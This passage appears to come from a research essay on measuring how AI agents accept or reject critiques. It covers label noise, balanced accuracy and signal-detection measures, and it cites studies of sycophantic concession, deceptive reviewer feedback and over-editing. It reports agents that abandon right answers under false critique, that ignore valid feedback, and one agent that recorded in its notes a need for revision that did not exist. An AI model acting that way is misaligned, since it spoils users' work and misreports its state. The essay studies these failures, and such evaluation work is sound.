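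The share of individual critiques that are wrong is much lower, because the average review contains nearly ten separate opinions. The researchers merged opinions on the same point into about 115,900 groups and kept a correct opinion from 108,600 of them, which left about 6% of the groups without one.

Even these labels are uncertain. Doctoral students checked 50 papers and put the labels' accuracy on disputes between authors and reviewers at 66.83%. Accuracy was 79.76% for accepted papers and 50.03%, about chance, for rejected ones. Deng and colleagues found that the students tended to side with the reviewer when the meta-review was negative, so some of their disagreement with the labels may be their own error. The method also misses mistakes that nobody disputes. If an author complies with an invalid critique, it is still labeled valid, and the author's wrongful acceptance is not recorded.

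*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors without relying on disputes. The team split reviews from NeurIPS 2021 into single claims, selected those that could be settled from the paper alone, and had a model check them. The model classified 18.2% of these claims as clearly refuted by the paper. However, it read the final version of each paper, and some authors may have added material that answered a fair criticism, so an evaluator should label each critique against the version the reviewer saw.

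Model judges are cheap enough to label every critique, but a judge may make the same mistakes as the author or reviewer, particularly if it is the same model. Another of Bui's coding experiments took its labels from hidden tests and a model judge, and a second model agreed with 496 of 506 sampled labels. That is good evidence that the labels are repeatable, but both models could be making the same mistake.

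A judge's categories may also differ from the ones the evaluator needs. The judge that Pereira and colleagues used sorts comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions and noise, which includes insignificant comments as well as false ones. An evaluator who treated all noise as invalid would penalise an author for accepting a true but minor critique.

### Critiques that don't fit two labels

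Suppose a reviewer of the flawed leap-year function writes that "1900 and 2000 should both return False". Only the claim about 1900 is valid. The evaluator can show the author the whole sentence but score its response to each claim separately. An author that fixes the result for 1900 and defends the result for 2000 gets both right. The evaluator should group claims from the same critique in any statistical test, just as it should group critiques of the same patch.

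Splitting a critique is harder when its parts depend on each other. In one example from c-CRAB, a developer limited some text entries to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a type of field without that limit. Claude Code, acting as a reviewer, noticed the same problem but suggested either following another field's 400-character limit or documenting the restriction. A model judge decided that the two reviewers raised the same concern, but the test required the human reviewer's solution, so the patch based on Claude's advice failed. Claude's diagnosis was right, but its remedy was weak. If the evaluator labels the two separately, an author can get full credit for accepting the diagnosis and choosing a better remedy.

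Other critiques are true but trivial, such as a complaint about a typo in a code comment. Refusing one is a wrongful rejection, though not a very important one. DoorDash weights findings by severity, with 4 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. Low-severity findings make up 46% of the real issues in DashBench's 105 cases but only 21% of the total weight. Grading by severity keeps minor critiques in the test while limiting their effect on the score, but it adds another judgement that labellers can get wrong. Labellers also shouldn't hide doubts about a critique's validity by giving it a low grade, since low severity doesn't make a probably false claim valid.

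Matters of taste are different because there may be no fact to check. "Rename *y* to *year*" is a valid critique if the project has a naming rule that the code breaks. If there is no such rule, the evaluator should leave the critique out of both error rates. Pereira and colleagues focus on defects partly because style is subjective. Evaluators could sort such cases as Liu and colleagues do, by labeling each claim with the kind of information that would settle it, then keeping those that the paper can settle.

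Some factual claims are also impossible to check with the available evidence. "This will be too slow in production" may be true, but the evaluator can't label it without production data. The simplest option is to mark such critiques as unclear and exclude them, but they may also be the hardest for an author to judge, so excluding them can make a protocol look better than it is.

One remedy is to report how much the excluded critiques could change the error rates. Suppose an author rejects 5 of 100 valid critiques and 15 of 20 unclear ones, and accepts 10 of 100 invalid ones. Without the unclear critiques, its wrongful rejection rate is 5% and its wrongful acceptance rate is 10%. If the unclear critiques are all valid, the wrongful rejection rate rises to 20 out of 120, or 16.7%. If they are all invalid, the wrongful acceptance rate rises to 15 out of 120, or 12.5%.

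### How label errors distort the scores

Even a moderate number of wrong labels can swamp the error that an evaluator is trying to measure. Suppose a protocol truly has 5% wrongful rejection and 10% wrongful acceptance, so it refuses 90% of invalid critiques. If 20% of the critiques labelled valid are in fact invalid, its measured wrongful rejection rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%

Of those 22 percentage points, 18 come from correct refusals. An accept-all author still scores 0%.

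More generally, let *r* be the true wrongful rejection rate, *a* the true wrongful acceptance rate and *e* the share of critiques labelled valid that are invalid. The measured wrongful rejection rate is

*r*′ = (1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *a*)

This can reverse the ranking of two protocols. A second protocol with 10% wrongful rejection and 60% wrongful acceptance is worse than the first on both errors. But its measured wrongful rejection rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate would choose it.

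Balanced accuracy is more robust. Let *f* be the share of critiques labelled invalid that are actually valid. If *B* is the true balanced accuracy and *B*′ the measured one, then

*B*′ − ½ = (1 − *e* − *f*)(*B* − ½)

With *e* and *f* both at 20%, the better protocol's score falls from 92.5% to 75.5%, and the worse one's from 65% to 59%. Their order stays the same, and authors who accept every critique or ignore every critique still score 50%. These figures assume that authors are as likely to accept a mislabelled critique as a correctly labelled one of the same true kind. In practice, an invalid critique that fooled the labeller may well fool the author too.

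Label errors also increase the amount of data needed to tell a 4% wrongful rejection rate from an 8% one. With perfect labels, this takes about 550 valid critiques per protocol. If 20% of the critiques labeled valid are actually invalid, and both protocols have 10% wrongful acceptance, the measured wrongful rejection rates become 21.2% and 24.4%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 2,700 critiques labeled valid per protocol.

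In principle, an evaluator can correct the score by having experts recheck a sample of labels without seeing the author's responses. Rearranging the formula gives

*r* = [*r*′ − *e*(1 − *a*)] / (1 − *e*)

But the result is very sensitive to *e*. With a measured rate of 22%, estimating *e* at 20% gives the true rate of 5%, while estimating it at 15% gives 10%. If experts recheck 100 critiques and find 20 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for *e* runs from about 13% to 29%. The corrected wrongful rejection rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 12%, even if the evaluator knows the wrongful acceptance rate exactly. With that much uncertainty, improving the labels makes more sense than adjusting the score.

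## From accepting a critique to changing the work

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator has to decide what counts as accepting a critique. What the author says, what it edits and whether the requirement passes afterwards can each give a different answer. Suppose a leap-year function is correct, but a reviewer wrongly claims that it should return True for 2100. One author replies "good catch" and resubmits the same code. Another agrees and restructures the century rule, but every result stays the same. A third agrees, deletes the rule and breaks the function. An evaluator would count three acceptances by reading the replies, two by comparing the files and one by running the tests.

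The same thing happens with valid critiques. If the reviewer points out that the flawed function returns True for 1900, an author may agree and then write the exception backwards, so that years divisible by 400 return False and other century years still return True. The function is still wrong for 1900 and is now wrong for 2000 too. Another author may dispute the critique at length and fix the function anyway.

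### Choosing what to count

Counting what the author says is the easiest way to measure acceptance, but it can badly misdescribe an author. An author that thanks every reviewer and changes nothing would be classed as accept-all, although it hands in exactly the same work as an ignore-all author. The evaluator also needs to use one definition of acceptance for both valid and invalid critiques. Agreeing with a false claim and neglecting a true one both seem wrong, so an evaluator might count words for invalid critiques and edits for valid ones. The author that thanks everyone would then have a 100% error rate on both kinds of critique and a balanced accuracy of 0%, while the ignore-all author would score 50% for identical work.

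Outcome scores have a different problem. They mix the author's judgement of the critique with its skill at revising. An author that accepts the critique about 1900 but writes the exception backwards gets the same failing score as one that refused the critique. But an author that refuses good critiques needs a protocol that makes it check them, while one that botches repairs needs something like a test to run before it resubmits.

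Both error rates should therefore be based on the edit. An author accepts a critique if it tries to make the change the critique calls for, and otherwise rejects it. The damage and repair rates are then calculated from the outcome of the edit.

| Critique | Author's response | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, about 2100 | Agrees but changes nothing | No error | Requirement still met |
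| Invalid, about 2100 | Restructures the century rule with no change in results | Wrongful acceptance | Requirement still met |
| Invalid, about 2100 | Deletes the century rule | Wrongful acceptance | Damage |
| Valid, about 1900 | Agrees but changes nothing | Wrongful rejection | No repair |
| Valid, about 1900 | Writes the exception backwards | No error | No repair, and damage to 2000 |
| Valid, about 1900 | Disputes the critique but fixes the function | No error | Repair |

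A person or a model judge has to read the author's edit, because a changed file doesn't show that the author accepted the critique. An author could reject the critique about 2100 and still edit the file by adding a comment that explains the century rule. If a third agent settles the dispute, its ruling is the decision, and the evaluator should check separately whether the author carried it out.

Concessions without edits should still be counted separately, because they can do harm later. Bui describes a coding session in which the agent had met all six of its goals and left its work unchanged after a vague complaint from a simulated user. But when the agent next updated its private claim record, it wrote that the implementation needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After another complaint, it rewrote the module, which then met only one of the six goals.

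### Agreement without action

A protocol that requires a solver to acknowledge critiques can reduce how often the solver acts on them. In the mathematics pipeline that Yang and colleagues studied, where the critics were real reviewer agents, one variant required the solver to acknowledge each critique in words. The share of useful critiques that led to a changed answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the final pass rate fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could comply by writing a sentence and keeping its answer. An evaluator who counted acknowledgements as acceptances would probably have scored this variant higher despite its worse results.

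Another variant put the reviewer's guidance directly into the solver's working context. Its final pass rate was 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline's, but only 22.7% of useful critiques led to a changed answer, a lower share than in the original. So the two measures can also move in opposite directions.

A count of changed answers would make the peer discussion in the same study look close to perfect, since 93.5% of useful critiques led to one. Most of those changes didn't fix the problem. Yang and colleagues sort the problems with a wrong first answer by what the team did next:

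| Response to a wrong first answer | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected the critique | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Tried to fix the answer and failed | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Repaired the answer | 11.0% | 25.7% |

About 21% of the attempts succeeded in the pipeline and 35% in the discussion. The discussion's largest problem was failed repair, which a reader could not detect from either the final accuracy or the uptake rate.

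### Low damage from an unreliable reviewer

Tanveer is the clearest case of an outcome that hides bad critiques. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the author, attempted 100 olympiad problems with numeric answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions: the author's own model, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that could solve almost none of the problems. Reviewers saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. If a reviewer found fault, the author received the written critique and revised the solution once.

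Tanveer calls a reviewer's verdict against an answer a "rejection", so a "false rejection" is a reviewer's mistake, whereas a wrongful rejection here is an author's mistake in rejecting a critique. It is clearer to say that the reviewer "faulted" an answer than that the reviewer "rejected" it.

| Outcome | Self-review (59 answers faulted) | Cross-family review (28 answers faulted) |
|---|---|---|
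| Repair: wrong answer becomes right | 9 (15%) | 12 (43%) |
| Damage: right answer becomes wrong | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| No change, answer was wrong | 9 (15%) | 3 (11%) |
| No change, answer was right | 15 (25%) | 1 (4%) |
| Miscorrection: wrong answer becomes a different wrong one | 23 (39%) | 12 (43%) |

Accuracy rose from 52% to 64% with the cross-family reviewer, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0005). With self-review it rose to 58%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and the difference between the two reviewers is also inconclusive (p = 0.24). Llama faulted only two answers and changed none, while roughly doubling token use.

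Self-review faulted 18 of the 52 correct answers. The author changed only 3 of those to wrong answers, which makes self-review look fairly safe, and returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. Damage was low because the author mostly didn't act on the bad critiques, which Tanveer calls revision inertia. In one of the 3 damaged cases, the author had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer used a theorem about nine-point circles to argue that some of them must coincide, and the author changed its answer to 7.

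A more compliant author could have done much worse with the same reviewer. If it had changed all 18 correct answers to wrong ones and still made its nine repairs, accuracy would have ended at 43%. Tanveer makes the same point without giving the figure. The 43% figure depends on giving in always ending badly, and three cases are weak evidence for that, since the true share of bad outcomes could be as low as about 30%. Because of the nine repairs, accuracy would have fallen below 52% only if more than nine of the 18 answers had gone wrong.

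"Inertia" may also be the wrong word for the author's behavior. Self-review faulted 41 wrong answers as well, and the author changed 32 of them (78%), compared with 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). An author that resisted all change would have changed both groups at similar rates. It may have checked the critiques and noticed which ones were false. It may instead have solved every problem again and reached the same answer where it had been right, so that the content of the critique hardly mattered. The outcome counts can't distinguish these explanations because they record only whether the final answer changed. A control condition with a neutral request to try again would help, as would coding what the author said about each critique.

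For the same reason, the counts give only rough error rates for the author. Under self-review, wrongful acceptance would be 3 out of 18 (17%) and wrongful rejection 9 out of 41 (22%). But a reviewer can fault a wrong answer for a false reason, and nobody labelled the individual critiques. An author that took a valid critique seriously, reworked the problem and made the same mistake again would also count as having rejected it.

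The experiment is a small pilot with one author, one benchmark, one band of difficulty and one round of revision. To stay within a provider's rate limit, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have prompted some complaints about missing reasoning. Even then, 16% of the cross-family reviewer's responses were unparseable, and Tanveer counted them as approval. That reviewer may therefore have missed fewer errors than reported, but it may also have raised more than the one recorded false alarm. If all 16 unparseable responses had faulted correct answers, it would have faulted 17 of the 52 correct answers, nearly as many as the 18 faulted by self-review. That is unlikely, but the difference between one false alarm and 18 is less certain than it looks.

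### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Failed repairs are common in other settings too. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured how often a changed answer ended up wrong, both in debate among three copies of a model over five rounds and in self-correction, where a single model reviews its own answer. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. The lowest figure came from Gemini 2.5 Flash debating graduate-level science questions, and the highest from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on school mathematics. In Tanveer's table, the equivalent figures are 74% for self-review (26 of 35 changes) and 50% for the cross-family reviewer (12 of 24).

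"Detection" in the title means only that the answer changed. There was no separate reviewer, and a model could change its answer without finding an error. The denominator also includes right answers that a model made wrong, so the range isn't simply the failure rate of attempted repairs. Nilayam and colleagues put changes to right answers at under 2% of all changes, but their accuracy figures suggest far more.

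When GPT-4.1 tried to correct its own answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and about 34% of the new answers were right. If nearly all the answers it changed had been wrong, accuracy would have risen by about 7.4 points, but it fell by 2. Changing answers that were already right must therefore have lowered accuracy by about 9.4 points, which would mean that roughly two in five changes were to right answers, unless replies that the scoring program couldn't read explain part of the fall. On this estimate, GPT-4.1 fixed about 60% of the wrong answers it changed, and most of its 66% "miscorrection" rate came from turning right answers into wrong ones.

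An older scheme avoids this mixture by scoring right and wrong first answers separately. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the Confidence Level as the probability that a right answer stays right after self-correction, and the Critique Score as the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. In Lee's equation for the change in accuracy, the Confidence Level is 1 − *k* and the Critique Score is *c*.

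The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they involved no outside critique and the models are long out of date. But they showed early on how easily a change in wording can improve a model's ability to keep right answers at the expense of its ability to fix wrong ones, or the reverse. When the prompt simply asked the question again, Llama 3 8B kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt urging confidence changed those figures to 96.2% and 14.6%, and one urging the model to look for errors changed them to 67.8% and 48.7%.

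Both scores are outcome measures, so they have the limitation described above. A model could get a Critique Score of 14.6% either by keeping its wrong answers or by repeatedly replacing them with other wrong answers.

### When a needless edit breaks nothing

When a critique is invalid, how often an agent edits its work can differ greatly from how often it makes the work worse. In one of Bui's coding experiments, on the SWE-Interact benchmark, simulated users made mistaken complaints without giving a failing case. Bui counted how often the agent then made an unnecessary edit and how often it broke a requirement that had been passing.

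| Gemini model and method | Unnecessary edits | False reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 3.8 Flash, with claim record | 7 of 14 (50%) | 0 of 14 |
| 4.0 Argon, ordinary | 22 of 38 (58%) | 3 of 38 (8%) |
| 4.0 Argon, with claim record | 8 of 35 (23%) | 0 of 35 |

Judged by false reversals alone, the ordinary agents handled mistaken complaints well, but judged by edits alone, they usually gave in. The complaints were vague, so almost any rewrite was a form of compliance, and the edit column is closer to a wrongful acceptance rate. It is also more useful for comparing protocols. False reversals were so rare that one or two cases could account for the whole difference on 3.8 Flash, whereas the drop in edits on 4.0 Argon is much harder to attribute to chance.

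The number of needless edits is a poor measure of damage, though. Bui also told 3.8 Flash to make the smallest edit that addressed the complaint. It edited after 15 of 16 mistaken complaints and broke a requirement in 5 of those cases. When told to restate the requirements first, it edited after all 11 mistaken complaints but broke a requirement only once. These samples are small, but they give no reason to think that needless edits cause damage at a fixed rate.

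Whether a needless edit is an error depends partly on how far one trusts the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful coding runs by 18 models, removing one block of code at a time from each patch and rerunning the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's blocks were unneeded by this measure. Yet when tested with extra inputs, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved, for example by making it raise or suppress an exception. An edit that passes every test may therefore still have changed something, and a person has to read it either way. The agents weren't responding to critiques, so the 11% doesn't estimate wrongful acceptance, but tests of edits made in response to critiques would have the same weakness.

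That supports counting the edit as an error. The author also acted on a false belief, and it was partly luck that nothing broke.

Still, the team asked for work that meets its requirements and got it. Test-based measures of waste are also rather strict. The same method counted a third of the code blocks in human developers' patches as unneeded, although the developers presumably wanted most of them. Some extra edits are useful. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits Goel and colleagues found were changes to test files, and the tests agents added caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) audited 100 passing repairs that had changed far more than necessary. Of the cases they could decide, 82.3% contained genuinely unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

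The two answers apply to different rates. A harmless edit made because of a false claim counts toward the wrongful acceptance rate but not the damage rate.

An evaluator can also check whether an edit was harmless by comparing the program's behaviour before and after on inputs that the tests don't cover. For the leap-year function, comparing the two versions over a few thousand years is easy and would leave little doubt. In a large codebase, calling an edit harmless usually means only that no test failed.

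## Telling good judgement apart from refusal to change

An author that wrongly accepts few critiques may be good at spotting false ones, or it may refuse nearly everything. Similarly, an author that wrongly rejects few may be good at spotting true ones, or it may give in to every critic. We can't tell which from a test that contains only one kind of critique. Two well-known tests have this weakness, one because it contains only false critiques and the other because it contains only true ones.

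### Tests with one kind of critique

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAFER-QA, a benchmark of 1,282 questions on which a reviewer agent gives misleading feedback. For each question, an agent with web access searched three times for evidence supporting a wrong answer, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if every search found plausible evidence. The reviewer then told the author agent that its answer was wrong and quoted the evidence. The author agent had instructions to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted, but after one round accuracy fell by more than 50% for most of the models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

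An author that ignored every critique would lose nothing on this benchmark. One version of the reviewer objects only to right answers, so no author could do better against it than by ignoring it. The results show that these models, now more than a year old, accepted too many well-documented false critiques, but they don't show whether a model that kept its answer had weighed the evidence.

Ming and colleagues also tried a reviewer that objects to every answer, and counted how often the author then corrected a wrong one. On WAFER-QA, authors did so in only 7.5% to 20.6% of cases. These low rates don't establish wrongful rejection, because the evidence always supported a wrong answer, so an author that followed it carefully would still have failed.

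Their results on ordinary questions are more informative. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a reviewer citing invented studies made GPT-4o abandon about 58% of its right answers, judging by the fall in accuracy. The figure for o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, was about 15%. When the reviewer objected to everything, the two models corrected nearly the same share of their wrong answers, 31% and 32%. So o4-mini doesn't seem to have been just less likely to change its answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two models got different questions wrong and each faced a reviewer built from the same model as itself.

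Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite kind of test in *Feedback Friction*. A solver attempted a problem, a second model with access to a nearly complete correct answer gave targeted feedback, and the solver tried again. Even so, models including Claude 3.7 with extended thinking fell short of the accuracy they should have reached by using the feedback fully. Sampling more varied answers and telling the solver to avoid its earlier wrong ones helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

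An author that accepts every critique would look ideal on this test if it could carry out the corrections. The test can't show whether the solvers' resistance would have been useful against a bad reviewer. The cause of the resistance is also unclear, because the two versions of *Feedback Friction* differ on it. The conference version reports that models resisted most on questions where they were confident, which Jiang and colleagues measured by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. The preprint lists confidence among the causes it rules out.

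*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) adds a control to tests of valid feedback by comparing how often a model fixes a flawed response with and without a user's comment on the flaw. On 2,000 responses with planted flaws, the larger model fixed 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it, so most of its apparent responsiveness did not depend on the comment. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

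The larger model gained 9 points from the comments and the smaller model gained 35, but the larger model had fewer flaws left to fix. If the comments never did harm, they led the larger model to fix 68% of the flaws it would otherwise have missed, and the smaller model 61%. On naturally occurring flaws, the same calculation gives 63% and 36%. An evaluator measuring wrongful rejection should therefore look at the flaws the author wouldn't have fixed unprompted. However, all this feedback was about real flaws, so an author that accepted every comment would again do well.

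### Balanced accuracy

A test with both kinds of critique gives two numbers. Let *H* be the share of valid critiques that an author accepts and *F* the share of invalid critiques that it accepts. *F* is the wrongful acceptance rate, and 1 − *H* is the wrongful rejection rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

balanced accuracy = ½[*H* + (1 − *F*)]

An author who ignores every critique and one who accepts every critique both score 0.50 regardless of the mix of valid and invalid critiques, so neither strategy benefits from an unbalanced test set.

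Balanced accuracy can't show which way an author errs, though. Consider three invented protocols, X, Y and Z:

| Protocol | Valid critiques accepted (*H*) | Invalid critiques accepted (*F*) | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 0.70 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Y | 50% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Z | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 2.56 | 0 |

On 100 valid and 100 invalid critiques, protocols X and Y each make 60 errors. Under X, 50 of those are wrongful acceptances, and the author spoils a lot of sound work. Under Y, 50 are wrongful rejections, and the author leaves a lot of flaws in place. Both protocols score 0.70 because the average weights the two kinds of error equally.

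### Discernment and readiness to concede

The last two columns come from signal-detection theory, which describes how an observer picks out a signal from noise. Suppose the author finds each critique convincing to some degree and accepts those above a threshold. Valid critiques are more convincing on average, but some invalid ones are convincing too, so any threshold produces errors. The author can do better by getting better at telling the two kinds apart or by choosing a better threshold.

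Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average valid critique and the average invalid one, measured in standard deviations. Readiness to concede depends on the criterion c, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The formulas are

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution and turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. For X, d′ is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28, and c is −½(1.28 + 0), or −0.64. For Y, d′ is 0 − (−1.28), again 1.28, but c is +0.64. The author concedes readily when c is negative and reluctantly when c is positive. X and Y judge critiques equally well, and Z judges them better than either.

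Separating judgement from threshold helps in deciding what to fix. If X's threshold moved to the midpoint, its author would accept 74% of valid critiques and 26% of invalid ones. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.74 with no improvement in judgement. If the author became so firm that it accepted only 1% of invalid critiques, it would accept just 15% of valid ones, and balanced accuracy would fall to 0.57. A change in balanced accuracy can therefore come from a change in either judgement or threshold, and one needs both *H* and *F* to find out which.

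Real models can differ in the way X and Y do. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to use a tool, which have the same structure as responses to critiques. On the When2Call benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

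Dong and colleagues also built FlipAct, a test in which a fixed rule computes how strongly each situation favours acting. Models judge whether it is wise to use a tool, such as a humidifier, in a given situation. The right answer flips between a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, but the knowledge needed stays the same. Across 44 models, discernment rose with size within a family, but readiness to act didn't follow size in the same way across families. Two releases of the same Mistral model, both with 24 billion parameters, fell on opposite sides of the neutral point. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a larger or newer author has a sensible threshold.

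### When d′ misleads

A rate of 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite, and small tests often produce such rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) avoids this with a standard correction, which adds half an acceptance to the count and one critique to the total. For example, zero acceptances out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11.

The correction makes d′ finite but also dependent on the size of the test. Suppose an author accepts 45 of 50 valid critiques and no invalid ones. Its d′ is 2.9 if the test has 10 invalid critiques and 3.8 if it has 100. An ignore-all author can't tell valid critiques from invalid ones, yet it gets a d′ of 0.5 when it faces 25 valid and 100 invalid critiques. It gets the correct value, zero, when there are equal numbers of each kind.

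The formula also assumes that valid and invalid critiques vary equally in how convincing they are, which may well be false. Valid critiques can range from a decisive failing test to a badly explained hunch, while invalid critiques from one template may all be about equally persuasive. Suppose persuasiveness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for invalid critiques, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for valid ones. With a lax threshold, an author might accept 84% of valid and 50% of invalid critiques, which gives a d′ of 1.0. If the same author became stricter and accepted 37% and 2%, its d′ would rise to 1.7, even though it had only refused more critiques and had not become better at telling valid from invalid ones.

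An evaluator can guard against this by running each protocol at several levels of firmness and plotting *H* against *F*. If one protocol accepts more valid critiques than another at every wrongful acceptance rate, it is better at telling valid critiques from invalid ones, whatever the shape of the distributions.

Any score is imprecise when there are few trials, but d′ looks more precise than it is. If X's rates came from 25 valid and 25 invalid critiques, the 95% interval around its d′ of 1.28 would run from about 0.4 to 2.1. With 238 of each, it would run from about 1.0 to 1.6.

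Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion, c, is relative to the mix of examples in a benchmark, so a c of 0.3 may not mean the same thing on two different test sets. The criterion also reflects any preference for a particular word. When they reversed their question and asked whether using the tool was a mistake, four of the 16 models turned out to be reluctant mainly because they favoured "No". An author that must reply ACCEPT or REJECT may have a similar preference. Asking "Is this critique mistaken?" for half of the critiques would reveal it.

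### Making authors more stubborn

Instructions to stand firm are the easiest way to reduce wrongful acceptance, but they may mostly move the threshold for accepting a critique. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how system prompts affect 13 models' refusals of unsafe requests. Prompts that stressed refusing and prompts that stressed answering had different effects on every model's criterion (its threshold for refusing). Effects on discernment (how well the models separated unsafe requests from safe ones) were smaller and less consistent. Making the prompts more explicit raised willingness to refuse but had no reliable effect on discernment. The task was different from judging critiques, and three of the models answered only 28 to 30 requests, but the results are a reason for caution about any protocol that consists only of an instruction.

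Bui tested this by having simulated users contest each model's answers with the 476 hints on Humanity's Last Exam described earlier, 238 valid and 238 mistaken. Bui used four prompts to tell agents, with increasing force, not to change their answers. As the prompts became stronger, agents followed fewer mistaken hints but also accepted fewer valid ones. The claim record did as well as or slightly better than the strongest prompt on every model. Bui also ran the test with criticism that contained no hint.

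| Gemini model | Hint: ordinary | Hint: strongest prompt | Hint: claim record | No hint: ordinary | No hint: strongest prompt | No hint: claim record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 56.9% | 61.3% | 63.0% | 25.6% | 43.3% | 45.4% |
| 3.5 Flash | 69.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 3.6 Flash | 70.4% | 75.2% | 76.1% | 48.5% | 62.0% | 57.4% |
| 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 54.6% | 65.3% | 62.2% |

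These figures are balanced accuracies, and they support the claim record less strongly than they first seem to. With hints, the claim record's lead over the strongest stubbornness prompt is at most 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 238 hints of each kind. Without hints, the stubbornness prompt did better on the two newer models. Agents given the prompt also had higher balanced accuracy than ordinary agents in every case, as one would expect if ordinary agents concede too readily.

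A shift in threshold could explain the whole gain from the claim record on 3.8 Flash. With invented acceptance rates of 95% for valid hints and 52% for mistaken ones, an author would score 71.6%. The same author would score 79.0% with a neutral threshold and unchanged discernment. An evaluator should therefore publish *H* and *F* alongside their average.

The columns without hints, where the criticism is vague, also show why reference strategies are worth running. An ignore-all author would score 50%, which is better than ordinary agents did on three of the four models. On 3.5 Flash-Lite, even the agent with the claim record scored below 50%. Scores can be this low because Bui counts outcomes, so an agent can abandon a right answer without being able to repair a wrong one.

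### Did claim records improve judgement?

Bui's other experiments allow a more direct check. One used 1,000 open-ended questions from SycEval, again with simulated users as the critics. Bui reports balanced accuracy and the share of right answers that agents abandoned, which together determine the share of wrong answers that agents repaired. The d′ and c values below count each repair as accepting a valid critique and each abandoned right answer as accepting an invalid one. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary agents first, then the figure for agents with a claim record.

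| Gemini model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.3% → 8.3% | 73.7% → 63.1% | 1.58 → 1.72 | 0.15 → 0.53 |
| 3.5 Flash | 9.4% → 5.4% | 64.2% → 45.8% | 1.68 → 1.50 | 0.48 → 0.86 |
| 3.6 Flash | 10.8% → 5.8% | 69.0% → 52.0% | 1.73 → 1.62 | 0.37 → 0.76 |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.9% → 6.4% | 61.1% → 55.0% | 1.41 → 1.65 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.5% → 3.6% | 43.5% → 35.2% | 1.21 → 1.42 | 0.77 → 1.09 |

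On these questions, the claim record made agents more reluctant to change their answers and did little for their judgement. It cut the share of abandoned right answers by about half, but repairs also fell on every model, by 6 to 18 points, and balanced accuracy fell on four of the five. The changes in d′ were small and went in both directions, whereas c rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 every time.

The hidden-test coding experiment shows a similar trade-off. Agents with the full claim record made fewer false reversals than ordinary agents but left more valid complaints without an edit. Pooled over the four Flash models, they made no edit in response to 42 of 95 valid complaints (44%), compared with 25 of 98 (26%) for ordinary agents. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, although differences between the two groups' patches may explain some of it.

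The experiment with 20 professional drafts provides the best evidence for improved judgement. In it, the early record cut false reversals sharply, while repairs barely changed. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.6. Because so few drafts were flawed, the interval around the rise in d′ includes zero.

In another test, the agent reviewed a finished patch and then received a complaint that cited no failing case. Ordinary agents abandoned 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement passed, and agents with a claim record abandoned 0.02%. An author that ignores every complaint would have abandoned none. Bui found that the complaint lowered ordinary agents' confidence about equally for requirements that passed and requirements that failed. Such a complaint makes an agent more willing to concede but gives it almost no information about whether it should.

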